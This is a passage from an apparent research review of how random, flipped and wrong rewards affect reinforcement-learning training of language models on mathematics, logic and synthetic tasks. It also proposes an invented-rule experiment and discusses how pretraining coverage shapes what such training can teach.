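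| Task | Group | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards | Random gain as a share of correct gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | competent, possibly contaminated | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 | 55% |
| Operation | competent, clean | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 | 48% |
| Counterfactual | competent, clean | 17.2 | 30.8 | 79.6 | 22% |
| SynLogic | not competent, clean | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 | 21% |
| BBH | not competent, clean | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 | a loss |

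The Operation result is evidence against the claim that random rewards only retrieve memorised answers. Llama showed a similar contrast without any sign of contamination. With random rewards, its score rose from 60.4 to 69.2 per cent on Operation and fell from 32.5 to 26.8 per cent on MATH-500.

The evidence that competence is the deciding factor is weaker. Haoze Wu and colleagues class BBH as a task Qwen is bad at and Counterfactual as one it is good at, yet Qwen started at 45.2 per cent on BBH and 17.2 per cent on Counterfactual. They sorted the tasks by pass@k rather than by these scores, but they give no numerical threshold. Random rewards also recovered about the same share of the gain on SynLogic as on Counterfactual, although the two tasks are in different groups.

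The Operation scores are also hard to interpret. All the logic runs trained on an easy version of SynLogic, so the gains on Operation came without training on Operation puzzles. In another experiment, Haoze Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on a single SynLogic puzzle that it never solved. Every reward was zero, so the algorithm should have had nothing to learn from, and they report that answer length and entropy hardly changed. Yet the Operation score rose from 27.2 to 69.2 per cent. This 42-point rise without any reward suggests that the initial score greatly understated what the model could already do, or that the evaluation was unstable. Either would make the random-reward gain of 26.4 points much less impressive.

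### A third arithmetic test

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) generated 375,000 arithmetic problems to avoid contamination. Each has one to three operations (addition, subtraction, whole-number division or remainder) on numbers of two to six digits. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct initially got 41.5 per cent right in one try. Training with correct rewards raised this to 93.2 per cent. With random rewards, the model did not improve and often got worse.

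Correct rewards mainly made the model more reliable at a task it could already do, rather than teaching it a new one. It could solve most of these problems before training, when pass@16 was 89.2 per cent, and training raised that only to 95.5. This is also evidence against the account given by Haoze Wu and colleagues, under which random rewards should have helped because the data were clean and the model was competent by their own kind of measure.

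Mao and colleagues found large random-reward gains on generated word problems, so contamination does not explain the whole pattern either. Most of the evidence fits the idea that random rewards help when a small change of habit, such as a better answer format, corrects many answers at once. Instruction-trained models may have less to gain this way. Tan and colleagues used one, and Mingqi Wu and colleagues likewise saw only marginal gains on MATH-500 from the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Llama's gain on Operation is an exception, so this remains a guess.

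Mao and colleagues also show how much a model's earlier training matters. They trained two neighbouring OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining gained 2.9 points on average, while the other, which had trained on 5 billion more tokens from the next stage, gained 13.7. That stage included school-style word problems much like those in the test, so the second checkpoint had just trained on the same type of problem, even though the test problems were newly generated. Mao and colleagues warn that generating problems from templates cannot guarantee that they are absent from a large corpus, and they distinguish remembering an answer from knowing how to find one.

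### Three degrees of novelty

A task can be new to a model in three ways. It may be a new instance of a familiar procedure, such as a sum with different numbers. It may combine familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. Or it may depend on a rule or procedure that is absent from the model's pretraining data. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, similarly divides problems into exploratory (more complex versions of known problems), compositional, and transformational (requiring an unconventional approach).

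All the generated arithmetic problems above can be solved with familiar methods, even though the specific problems are new. A ten-step RandomCalculation problem is longer than most textbook sums, but evaluating nested brackets from the inside out is standard. SynLogic includes familiar puzzle types, such as sums with letters in place of digits. Operation puzzles go slightly further by defining a new mathematical symbol that the model must use in a calculation. Since the prompt defines the symbol in terms of ordinary arithmetic, the model has to combine familiar steps.

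Several experiments test new combinations more deliberately. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models play Countdown, combining given numbers to reach a target. The training data excluded every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C or a longer related form. The original model could write such expressions but very rarely matched them to the right puzzles, even with 512 times the sampling budget used in training. After reinforcement learning on the other puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B successfully produced the missing patterns. The heavy sampling before training makes this result better evidence than a low starting score alone.

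*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning can combine skills into longer chains if supervised training has first taught the model each skill. With that preparation, Llama-3.2-1B reached 37 per cent in the paper's zero-shot test. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) controls its tasks even more tightly. Each task applies a series of precisely defined transformations to a string, the reward depends only on the final string, and the test uses combinations that never occurred in training.

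*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) most clearly contrasts a new combination with a new procedure. In it, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote programs to simulate moving objects. After training on separate kinds of motion, the model solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined them, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems with qualitatively different motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

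| Task | What is new about it |
|---|---|
| RandomCalculation and the other generated arithmetic | the instance |
| SynLogic | mostly the instance |
| Operation puzzles | a combination of known steps, defined in the prompt |
| Countdown with missing solution patterns, string transformations, combined motions | a combination of known steps |
| Periodic motion, *OMEGA*'s transformational problems | closer to a new procedure |

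Even the lower rows of this table mostly describe what was missing from reinforcement learning. Pretraining may have included periodic motion or the unconventional approaches in *OMEGA*, and only controlling the pretraining corpus could fully rule that out. The studies of combining skills also used accurate rewards, so they do not test whether a model can still learn to combine them when some rewards are wrong.

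### A task with an invented rule

A designer can avoid searching the corpus by choosing the rule at random after pretraining ends. The model may already be able to follow rules of that type, but it cannot have learned during pretraining which one the designer chose.

For example, an invented operation called "zorn" could work on strings of the letters k, m, p and t. It reads a string from left to right and writes one letter for each letter it reads. The letter it writes depends on the letter it is reading and on the one it wrote just before:

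| Last letter written | Reads k | Reads m | Reads p | Reads t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **k** | p | k | t | m |
| **m** | t | m | k | p |
| **p** | m | p | k | t |
| **t** | k | t | m | p |

The last letter written counts as k at the start, so finding the zorn of "mtkp" starts in row k, where reading m gives k. Reading t in row k then gives m, reading k in row m gives t, and reading p in row t gives m. The answer is "kmtm".

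The model must give the zorn of "mtkp" from a prompt that omits the table, so it can find the rule only through its rewards. Each row is a random shuffle of the four letters, which allows 24⁴ = 331,776 tables. A few lines of code can check any answer exactly, so the only wrong rewards are those the experimenter adds. The task involves no long decimals and doesn't need a graded reward.

A longer string makes the task deeper and a lucky guess less likely. A random guess is right once in 16 tries for two letters, once in 256 for four and once in 65,536 for eight. Giving the same answer every time does no better on average, because under any table each possible answer is correct for exactly one input. Mao and colleagues also tested questions about invented facts, but a guess there is right 25 per cent of the time. Training could use short strings, so that the model sometimes succeeds, and the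 main test could use long ones, where luck hardly matters and the model cannot have memorised the answers.

Shortcuts can still let a model guess some answers without learning the table. For the input "mmmm", if the first letter written is k, the operation stays in the same row and the whole answer must be "kkkk". That answer is right for a quarter of all tables. The designer should write a program that guesses answers from the rules for making tables, without access to the table in use, and remove the inputs whose answers it often gets right.

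The same task family covers all three degrees of novelty. Once a model has learned one table, an unseen string is a new instance. If it has learned two tables separately, applying one after the other is a new combination. A freshly drawn table is a new rule.

### Checking that the rule really is unfamiliar

A low starting score is not enough to show that a task is beyond a model's pretraining competence. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo-2 checkpoints that each solved 3.5 per cent of the study's generated arithmetic problems before training. With the same correct rewards, one reached 55 per cent in its best run and the other only 8.5 per cent. The two checkpoints differed greatly in what they were ready to learn, despite their equal starting scores.

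For zorn, the designer can test the model with and without the table in the prompt. Without it, the model should do no better than guessing over thousands of samples and several phrasings. Success with the table would show that the model can already carry out the steps and lacks only the rule. If it still fails, training has to teach both the rule and how to apply it, which makes the experiment harder to interpret.

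Worked examples are a good way to bring out a hidden ability on ordinary tasks, but here they reveal parts of the table. Success with them therefore shows only that the model can learn the rule, not whether it already knew it. Trying several tables is more useful. If the model learns one much faster than the rest, that table may happen to resemble something familiar, such as addition that wraps around after 3.

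That resemblance also makes a comparison task possible. The designer can let the four letters stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, use a table for wrap-around addition and explain this in the prompt. The strings, the checker and the odds of guessing stay the same, but the rule is familiar. The step from MATH-500 to RandomCalculation lacked this control because it changed the difficulty and the reward as well as the contamination.

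Learning zorn amounts to memorising 16 arbitrary entries, which is far from learning a real technique in mathematics or biology, and this limits what the task can show. But any rule explainable in a paragraph consists of steps that a capable model probably knows, so new combinations can't be sharply separated from new procedures. The random draw at least guarantees that one necessary piece of information was missing from the pretraining data.

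### Noise between the extremes

Mingqi Wu's and Haoze Wu's groups used rewards that were correct, random or systematically wrong. Real verifiers usually fall in between. Tan and colleagues tested these intermediate levels of noise by reversing varying shares of the rewards on their arithmetic problems. More noise slowed training and lowered the final score, and with enough noise training collapsed.

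Tan and colleagues also trained the model on its own majority vote, a verifier whose errors are systematic because they follow the model's own mistakes. Final accuracy was 57.6 per cent. Correcting half of the false positives during training raised it to 83.1 per cent, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0 per cent. Correcting every false negative raised it only to 74.8 per cent. They conclude that rewarding wrong answers does more harm than failing to reward right ones. Most of the verifier's errors were false positives, so the difference partly reflects their number, but false positives were also more harmful in other runs that held the total noise constant. All of these results are for problems that the model could usually solve within 16 tries.

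A zorn experiment would need three arms, each repeated with perhaps eight different tables:

- **Clean rewards.** If the model does not learn the table here, the other arms are uninformative.
- **Partly flipped rewards,** for example 10, 20 and 40 per cent. The flips should apply to single answers, because whole-prompt flips do nothing in GRPO when every answer in the group is wrong.
- **Random rewards.** Accuracy should stay at the guessing rate, since neither the prompt nor the reward contains any information about the table. The designer should count badly formatted answers separately, as learning the format could lift a model from zero up to the guessing rate. A rise well above that rate would point to a leak or a bug.

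On zorn, unlike on arithmetic, no elicitation can reveal the table, so any clear gain above guessing in the clean arm is learning.

The two hypotheses about noise predict different results for the partly flipped arm. If models tolerate noise because they already have the ability, flips should do much more damage on zorn than on the wrap-around addition task, and longer training should not undo the damage. If a J above zero is enough, the noisy runs should eventually catch up with the clean run.

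Even if a J above zero is enough for the model to learn eventually, learning could take a long time. The number of samples that a simple policy-gradient update needs is roughly proportional to q(1 − q)/J², where q is the share of answers that earn a reward. With 10 per cent flips, J is 0.8. By this formula, noise initially slows training by a factor of 1.6 for a model that is right half the time, 3.4 for one that guesses two-letter strings, and 37 for one that guesses four-letter strings. These factors shrink as the model improves. Noise should therefore slow early training far more on zorn than on a familiar task.

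Two-letter strings make it practical to run the noisy condition ten times as long as the clean one, which leaves a wide margin for slower learning. Long runs also matter because progress may come suddenly. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, the success rate jumped near step 200 of a 300-step run, so a researcher who stopped at step 150 would have missed most of the improvement.

The sharpest comparison would match the starting success rates, for example by pairing two-letter zorn strings with arithmetic problems that the model solves once in 16 tries. That rate would reflect partial skill on the arithmetic but only luck on zorn. If existing ability protects a model from noise, the arithmetic runs should lose less from the same reward flips. If only J and the success rate matter, both sets of runs should slow down by about the same factor.

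## The same share of wrong labels across domains and pretraining histories

The closest existing experiment to that comparison uses real domains instead of an invented rule. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman and colleagues gave models the same share of wrong labels in mathematics, science and graph puzzles, which they regard as areas of high, moderate and low exposure during pretraining. The ranking is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it directly because neither Alibaba nor Meta has published the models' pretraining data.

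Rahman and colleagues used four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, two of them specialised in mathematics, and two instruction-trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. The mathematics and science problems came from existing collections, and a program generated two kinds of graph puzzle. In Quantum Lock, the model must find a sequence of button presses that turns one number into another. In Largest Island, it must find the biggest connected patch in a grid. These puzzles were too hard for the smaller models, so the researchers trained only Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them.

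### The noise sweep

To corrupt a prompt, Rahman and colleagues sampled 96 answers from the model and used the most frequent wrong one as the label. Each run corrupted a fixed share of 2,048 training prompts, ranging from none to 90 per cent, or all of them in some Qwen runs. Training ran for 496 GRPO updates, each with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt. Each prompt therefore appeared about 15 times, always with the same label.

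With up to 30 per cent wrong labels, test accuracy stayed close to the result with clean labels in most of the seven combinations of model and domain. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70 per cent. Qwen got worse on graph puzzles from 50 per cent upwards, as did Llama on mathematics and science. Taken at face value, these results fit the first hypothesis, because noise did the most damage where pretraining had prepared the model least.

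The stated noise rates may be too high, however, and by different amounts in different domains. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4 per cent of the model-generated "wrong" labels in an earlier mathematics dataset were right, and Rahman and colleagues describe no similar check. If the same proportion held here, a stated noise rate of 70 per cent would really be about 59 per cent. Matching software is most likely to miss right answers in mathematics and science, where the same answer can be written in many ways. The graph puzzles have their own checkers, which should make fewer such mistakes. So Qwen may have faced less noise in mathematics and science, the two domains where it looked robust.

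### One prompt with a wrong label

A wrong label behaves quite differently from a random flip. Suppose that two of a model's eight answers to a prompt are right, three give its favourite wrong answer, and the other three are wrong in various ways. GRPO computes these advantages:

| Reward | Each right answer | Each favourite wrong answer | Each other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
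| Favourite wrong answer as the label | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Correct label, all eight rewards flipped | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |

Flipping a prompt's rewards does more damage to the right answers in a single step than a wrong label does. But if the experimenter redraws the flips at a 30 per cent rate each time the prompt appears, the prompt gets the correct rewards on about 11 of its 15 appearances, and a right answer's average advantage is +0.69. A wrong label penalizes the right answer every time. Plesner and colleagues, who redrew their flips, warn that such experiments do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots.

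The two kinds of noise also give different values of J at the same nominal rate. A wrong label rejects every right answer and accepts some share s of the wrong ones, so J on that prompt is −s. If a share w of the prompts have wrong labels, the average over all prompts is

average J = (1 − w) − w × s

In the example, three of the six wrong answers match the label, so s is 0.5. With 30 per cent wrong labels, the average J is 0.55, compared with 0.4 for 30 per cent random flips. This may partly explain why Llama stayed near its clean result at 30 per cent here, while the same rate of flips ruined Lv and colleagues' Llama run.

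With 70 per cent wrong labels, the average J is −0.05. It would be above zero only if fewer than 43 per cent of the wrong answers matched the label, and it falls further if training makes the most common wrong answer more frequent. Qwen kept its gains at this noise rate, so either its wrong answers were well spread out or something other than a positive average J explains the gains.

One possible explanation is that the models learned the answer format, since even a wrong label rewards only answers that the checker can find. The Qwen models were mostly base models, which had much to gain from learning the format, while both Llama models had already been instruction-tuned.

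The other candidate is transfer from the correctly labelled prompts. At 70 per cent noise, about 614 of the 2,048 labels are still correct. In separate runs with clean labels, Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen did about as well in mathematics with 8 training problems as with 2,048, while Llama depended heavily on having more problems. Llama's apparent sensitivity to noise could therefore come partly from a shortage of usable problems.

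### Misleading labels or missing ones?

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, ran an experiment that separates these two effects. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with two kinds of wrong label. An "inactive" label is a string the model practically never produces, so every answer to that prompt fails and the prompt drops out of training. An "active" label is one of the model's own wrong answers. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 24.8:

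| Share of wrong labels | Inactive labels | Active labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Between 30 and 70 per cent, active labels lowered performance by less than 2 points more than inactive ones did, so losing the prompts did nearly as much harm as training on wrong labels for them. At 90 per cent, the model still gained more than 11 points from the 80 remaining good labels when the others were inactive, but it ended up worse than before training when they were active. The large gap at 10 per cent does not fit this pattern and suggests that differences of a few points here mean little.

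Some of the damage also doesn't appear in the mathematics scores. On three tests of science and general knowledge, outside the training domain, the model averaged 54.7 with 70 per cent inactive labels and 46.7 with active ones. Yang and colleagues took their active labels from the model's current wrong answers during training, whereas Rahman and colleagues fixed theirs in advance. Labels taken during training are probably more harmful, because they change along with the model's answers and so the model can't move away from them.

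Yang and colleagues explain the tolerance by transfer between prompts. They prove that, early in training, right answers gain on wrong labels as long as the share of wrong labels is below

k × C / (k × C + N)

where C and N are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and noisy prompts. The constant k measures how much an update towards the right answer on a clean prompt also favours the right answer on a noisy one. If C and N are equal, the limit is 33 per cent for a k of 0.5 and only 9 per cent for a k of 0.1. In their run with 50 per cent active noise, the model's majority answer did become more accurate on the wrongly labelled problems at first, before those problems fell behind.

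The proof assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong label. This assumption fails in the example with two right answers and three instances of the most common wrong answer, and it will fail for almost every problem in a task the model can hardly do. Transfer may also be weaker on such a task if the model has no general method that clean prompts could strengthen. Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude problems whose right answer the model cannot produce. Their theory gives a reason to expect less tolerance of wrong labels on unfamiliar tasks, but it is not a test of that prediction.

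Weak ability can also protect a model from wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi point out that a model too weak to produce the answer that triggers a faulty reward cannot exploit the fault. Rahman and colleagues' procedure rules out this protection, at least at first, because every wrong label is an answer the model already gives.

### Saturation and faithfulness

Rahman and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which models tolerate noise. The first candidate was how soon training saturates, meaning how soon the reward on the training prompts stops rising. They measured this on just eight correctly labelled problems:

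| Model | Mathematics | Science | Graph puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B, or 7B on graphs) | step 302 | step 268 | step 151 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | step 170 | step 161 | not run |
| Llama Instruct (3B, or 8B on graphs) | step 55 | step 61 | step 29 |

A long rise in reward usually came with real improvement. By the time its reward levelled off, Qwen2.5-1.5B had gained 42.6 points on MATH-500 and Llama 10.8. The combinations of model and domain that saturated sooner were also generally less robust to wrong labels. But Qwen on graph puzzles, which Rahman and colleagues count as fragile, saturated only ten steps earlier than Qwen2.5-1.5B on science, where they describe Qwen as robust. The saturation step distinguishes Llama from Qwen much better than it distinguishes Qwen's strong domains from its weak one.

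Their second candidate was reasoning faithfulness, which here means whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. OpenAI's o3 model labelled each response as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned, whether or not the answer was right. In mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers had reasoning that supported them. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers to the training problems. Its responses were more varied than Qwen's, which counts against the idea that models fail because they explore too little.

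The explanation is more complicated outside mathematics. In science, nearly all the models' correct answers had supporting reasoning, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama were about equal. Rahman and colleagues therefore combined the two measures by counting how varied the faithful responses were. In each domain, the model that generalised best also had the most varied faithful responses. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it needs a test on new models and domains, because they arrived at it after neither measure had worked alone and each estimate uses only eight prompts.

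The training rewards provide more direct evidence of memorisation. With most models, more wrong labels meant lower rewards throughout training, as expected if wrong answers are harder to fit. But Llama's reward curves in mathematics were nearly the same at every noise level, which means it learned to give the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones.

A less damning explanation is that the correct and wrong labels were equally easy to fit. Each wrong label was the model's most common wrong answer, so this would be true if Llama initially gave that answer about as often as the correct one. Testing the trained model on reworded training problems with new numbers would help to settle this. A model that had memorised question and answer pairs should do worse on these problems, while one that had learned a wrong method should make the corresponding new mistake.

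Rahman and colleagues also replaced the labels with the model's own majority-vote answers, and the reward then no longer tracked accuracy at all. Late in one science run, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a mechanics problem. Its answers all agreed, so they all earned the full reward. Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model improved under majority voting.

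### Changing the pretraining history

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so Rahman and colleagues also varied the training history of a single model. They trained a copy of the Llama 3.2 3B base model on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned this copy and the original on 43,500 mathematics problems, once with full reasoning traces and once with final solutions only, which gave four starting points. Meta's own instruction-trained version was the fifth.

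After reinforcement learning with 70 per cent wrong labels, the results were:

| Starting model | Change on the test problems |
|---|---|
| Base, then final solutions | no meaningful improvement |
| Base, then reasoning traces | no meaningful improvement |
| Further pretraining, then final solutions | modest gains |
| Further pretraining, then reasoning traces | the largest gains |
| Meta's instruction-trained version | flat or falling |

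Rahman and colleagues stress that fine-tuning on reasoning traces is necessary for substantial learning under weak supervision. This is consistent with their runs with only eight problems or with majority voting, where the further pretraining achieved little without the traces. With wrong labels, however, the further pretraining alone produced some improvement where there had been none, and fine-tuning on the traces increased the gain.

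This is the best causal evidence so far that a model's earlier training affects how well it learns from noisy rewards. It is weaker evidence about tolerance to noise, because the model with both treatments may learn better from any reward. Showing that it tolerates noise better would require measuring how much worse each model does when the labels are 70 per cent wrong than when they are clean. The noise sweep included a run on 2,048 clean labels for Meta's instruction-trained version, but Rahman and colleagues report no such run for the four models they prepared themselves.

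The runs with eight correctly labelled problems partly fill this gap. The base model fine-tuned on reasoning traces improved modestly when trained on those eight, but made no meaningful progress when trained on the 2,048 problems, even though about 614 of those were labelled correctly. A shortage of correct labels cannot explain this, so unless the choice of problems made the difference, the wrong labels must have harmed training.

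The intervention also does not test a task that pretraining left out, because training on 52 billion tokens of mathematics made the mathematics problems much more familiar to Llama. The experiment shows that developers can make a model more responsive to noisy rewards by preparing it for the task first. That is useful where suitable text exists, but it does not establish how much reward noise training can tolerate where there is no such text.

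### The problems that the filter removed

All these runs used only problems that the model had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 tries. A problem that the model solves once in 100 tries has a 15 per cent chance of passing this filter, and one that it solves once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6 per cent chance. So even in the "low exposure" domain, the model could already solve almost all the training puzzles some of the time. Leaving the smaller models out of the graph experiments removed more of the cases in which a model would have had to learn something new.

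Rahman and colleagues sorted the problems left after filtering into 15 groups, according to whether the model had solved them in 1, 2 or up to 15 of 16 attempts, and drew from each group in turn. If every group had enough problems, the average starting success rate on the training set was about 50 per cent for every model and domain. In that case, a lower average success rate would not explain why Qwen did worse on noisy graph puzzles than on noisy mathematics. Some other difference between the domains would have to explain it, and pretraining exposure is only one possibility.

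Graph puzzles also differ from mathematics problems in their format, answers and checkers, and the Qwen model that trained on them was larger than most of the others. The variety of the problems may matter most. A model can make many unrelated mistakes on two thousand mathematics problems, but the graph puzzles come in only two kinds. If a model wrongly counts diagonal neighbours as connected in Largest Island, its most common wrong answers to hundreds of grids may all follow from that one mistake. By training on those wrong labels, the model then learns a consistent wrong method that it can apply to new grids. Noise of this kind could be just as harmful on a familiar task.

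### Turning it into a direct test

The easiest improvement is to report the results by starting success rate. Rahman and colleagues already have the 15 difficulty groups, so they could measure, at each noise level, how much a model gains on held-out problems that it initially solved 1, 8 or 15 times out of 16. They could also add the problems the model initially failed all 16 times to the test set without training on them, after sampling far more than 16 answers to see which ones are out of reach.

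Three further training arms would show what the noise itself does:

- **Clean labels on all 2,048 prompts,** for the four Llama models that lack such a run, to measure the loss from noise.
- **The correctly labelled prompts alone.** If this run does as well as the noisy one, the wrong labels cost only the prompts they spoiled.
- **Random flips with the same average J.** If half of a model's wrong answers match the wrong label, 50 per cent wrong labels and 37.5 per cent flips both give a J of 0.25. Any remaining difference comes from the structure of the errors.

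Experimenters could separate the effect of familiarity from that of format by keeping the puzzle and changing its rule. In one version of Largest Island, squares would connect to their ordinary neighbours. In the other, they would connect to squares a chess knight's move away. The grids, answers and checker would look the same. The prompt should state the rule in both versions, and the experimenters should compare puzzles with matching starting success rates. This would test a new combination of familiar steps rather than a hidden rule like zorn's.

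The pretraining intervention could become a crossover, in which one copy of Llama gets extra mathematical text and another gets the same amount of text about graphs and grids. Both copies would then train on both domains, with clean and with noisy labels. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) have released two of the existing starting points, *Llama-3.2-3B-CPT-Math*, which has had only the further pretraining, and *Llama-3.2-3B-CPT-Math-ThinkSFT*, which has also been fine-tuned on reasoning traces. If exposure to a domain protects a model from noise there, wrong labels should harm each copy less in the domain its extra text covered. If the mathematical copy does better in both domains, the extra text has probably improved its reasoning in general. The rest of Llama's pretraining data would still be unknown, and only pretraining a model on a known corpus would solve that problem.

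## Models pretrained on a known corpus

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only sharpens the ones it has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that trained models beat their base models when each gets one try, but often lose that advantage when both get many. They conclude that the ability was there before training. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *ProRL*. After prolonged reinforcement learning, their model solved some problems that the base model failed even when sampled extensively.

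Experimenters who write the whole pretraining corpus know which skills it covers and how often, and they can pretrain a second model on a corpus that differs in only one respect. The two sides cannot settle their disagreement with ordinary models, because nobody knows exactly what was in those models' pretraining data. Testing an ordinary model on an invented rule like zorn's helps only in part, because experimenters still don't know which related skills appeared in its data or how often.

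### Coverage and the edge of competence

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used a problem generator to create such a corpus. The generator builds a graph of quantities that depend on one another, then turns it into a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. For example, a zoo might have 4 lions, 3 more elephants than lions, and as many parrots as lions and elephants together. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and the same calculation can appear in any of the three settings.

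They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of these problems, each with 2 to 10 operations, and their worked solutions. In testing, they counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final number were right. The base model could solve nearly all problems of up to 10 operations within 128 tries, some of those with 11 to 14, and almost none of those with 15 to 20. They then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

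On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, so it only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On problems with more than 10 operations, training on those with 11 to 14 raised pass@128 by up to 42 per cent, and the gain extended to problems with 15 to 20. Training on much easier or much harder problems brought little improvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability only where pretraining coverage is thin and the training problems lie at the "edge of competence", meaning that the model usually fails them but sometimes succeeds.

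This would explain the dispute, since Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, while *ProRL* found its gains on synthetic puzzles that pretraining hardly covers. The explanation seems sensible, but 128 tries is a small number for calling an ability new, since a skill that appears once in 10,000 tries would almost never appear in 128.

Reinforcement learning can succeed after only a little relevant pretraining. In another experiment, the pretraining corpus contained zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations but school problems with only 2. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of all lengths. The model did not learn to solve long school problems when school problems made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining corpus, but when they made up 1 per cent, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

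The kind of exposure mattered too. In a third experiment, school problems again made up 0.1 per cent of pretraining but had up to 20 operations. The skill now carried over to school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. Counting the school problems in the two corpora would not have revealed this difference between them.

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a one-layer transformer that must follow a chain of links to its end and is rewarded only for its final answer. They prove that with enough short chains in the training data, the model learns a method that also works on long ones. They also prove that learning becomes infeasible as the share of short chains goes to zero, even though every reward is correct.

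Reinforcement learning seems able to teach a model something at the edge of its competence, but correct answers are rare there, so false positives in the reward can easily outnumber them.

### New procedures from old steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a small transformer on a string-rewriting game in which they could inspect every step of a solution. Each of 20 letters can expand into certain longer strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. For example, if b expands into dff, then dff contracts into b. The pretraining text consisted of random chains of these moves, with one expansion or contraction at each step.

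During reinforcement learning, the model received a long string and had to contract it to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, even the shortest series of single contractions exceeded this limit, so the model had to use shortcuts, such as going straight from bae to a when ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a. The pretraining text contained no shortcuts, so these were new combinations of known steps.

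The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries per problem. After GRPO, the model could solve problems at both levels within 16 tries. Zero successes in 32,768 samples is strong evidence that these problems were beyond the base model, but it is still compatible with an average success rate of about 1 in 11,000. The token limit also creates some of the difficulty. A base model with more room might have managed with single steps, though more room would probably not have been enough, because the base model solved only 62.5 per cent of problems in 1,024 tries even at the easiest level, where the single steps did fit.

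The shortcuts began to spread only around iteration 5,000 and did not overtake single contractions until around iteration 12,500, so a short noisy run would be misleading here too.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining text. Making contractions more likely at each step produced both more contractions overall and longer unbroken runs of them, and the model later developed more shortcuts. To separate these two possible causes, they made a control corpus with the same overall share of contractions but shorter runs. The model pretrained on it largely failed to develop shortcuts. Developing shortcuts therefore depended on practice at reducing a string over several consecutive steps, not on the number of contractions alone.

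Finally, they compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which simply trains the model to imitate its own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then levelled off, and it produced many more invalid rewrites. The reward made these possible, since it checked the format and the final letter but not whether each rewrite obeyed the rules. GRPO weeds out many invalid rewrites because it also learns from failures. In a group of G answers with n successes, its total push on any feature of an answer is

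√(n(G − n)) × (share of successes with the feature − share of failures with it)

Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures. The push on that rewrite is 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, so GRPO makes it less likely, while rejection fine-tuning would train the model to reproduce it from the successful answer.

Under the same formula, wrong rewards could interfere with learning. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one of the failures, the push against the bad step weakens to −0.58. If it mistakenly rejects the success that had no invalid rewrite, the push becomes +0.58, and the update reinforces the bad step. Random errors should average out over many groups, but each new procedure has to persist despite them while it is still rare.

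### Components without combinations

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separates knowledge of the component skills from practice in combining them. It uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including both kinds.

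Qu fine-tuned three small models on the single operations until they performed each one almost perfectly. Some copies were also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined operations. All copies then received the same 150 GRPO updates, with a reward only for solutions in which every step was correct. The scores below are percentages on 150 held-out problems, and those after training are averages of three runs.

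| Model and earlier training | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, components only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| with 100 combinations | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| with 300 combinations | 75.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, components only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| with 100 combinations | 4.6 | 7.3 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
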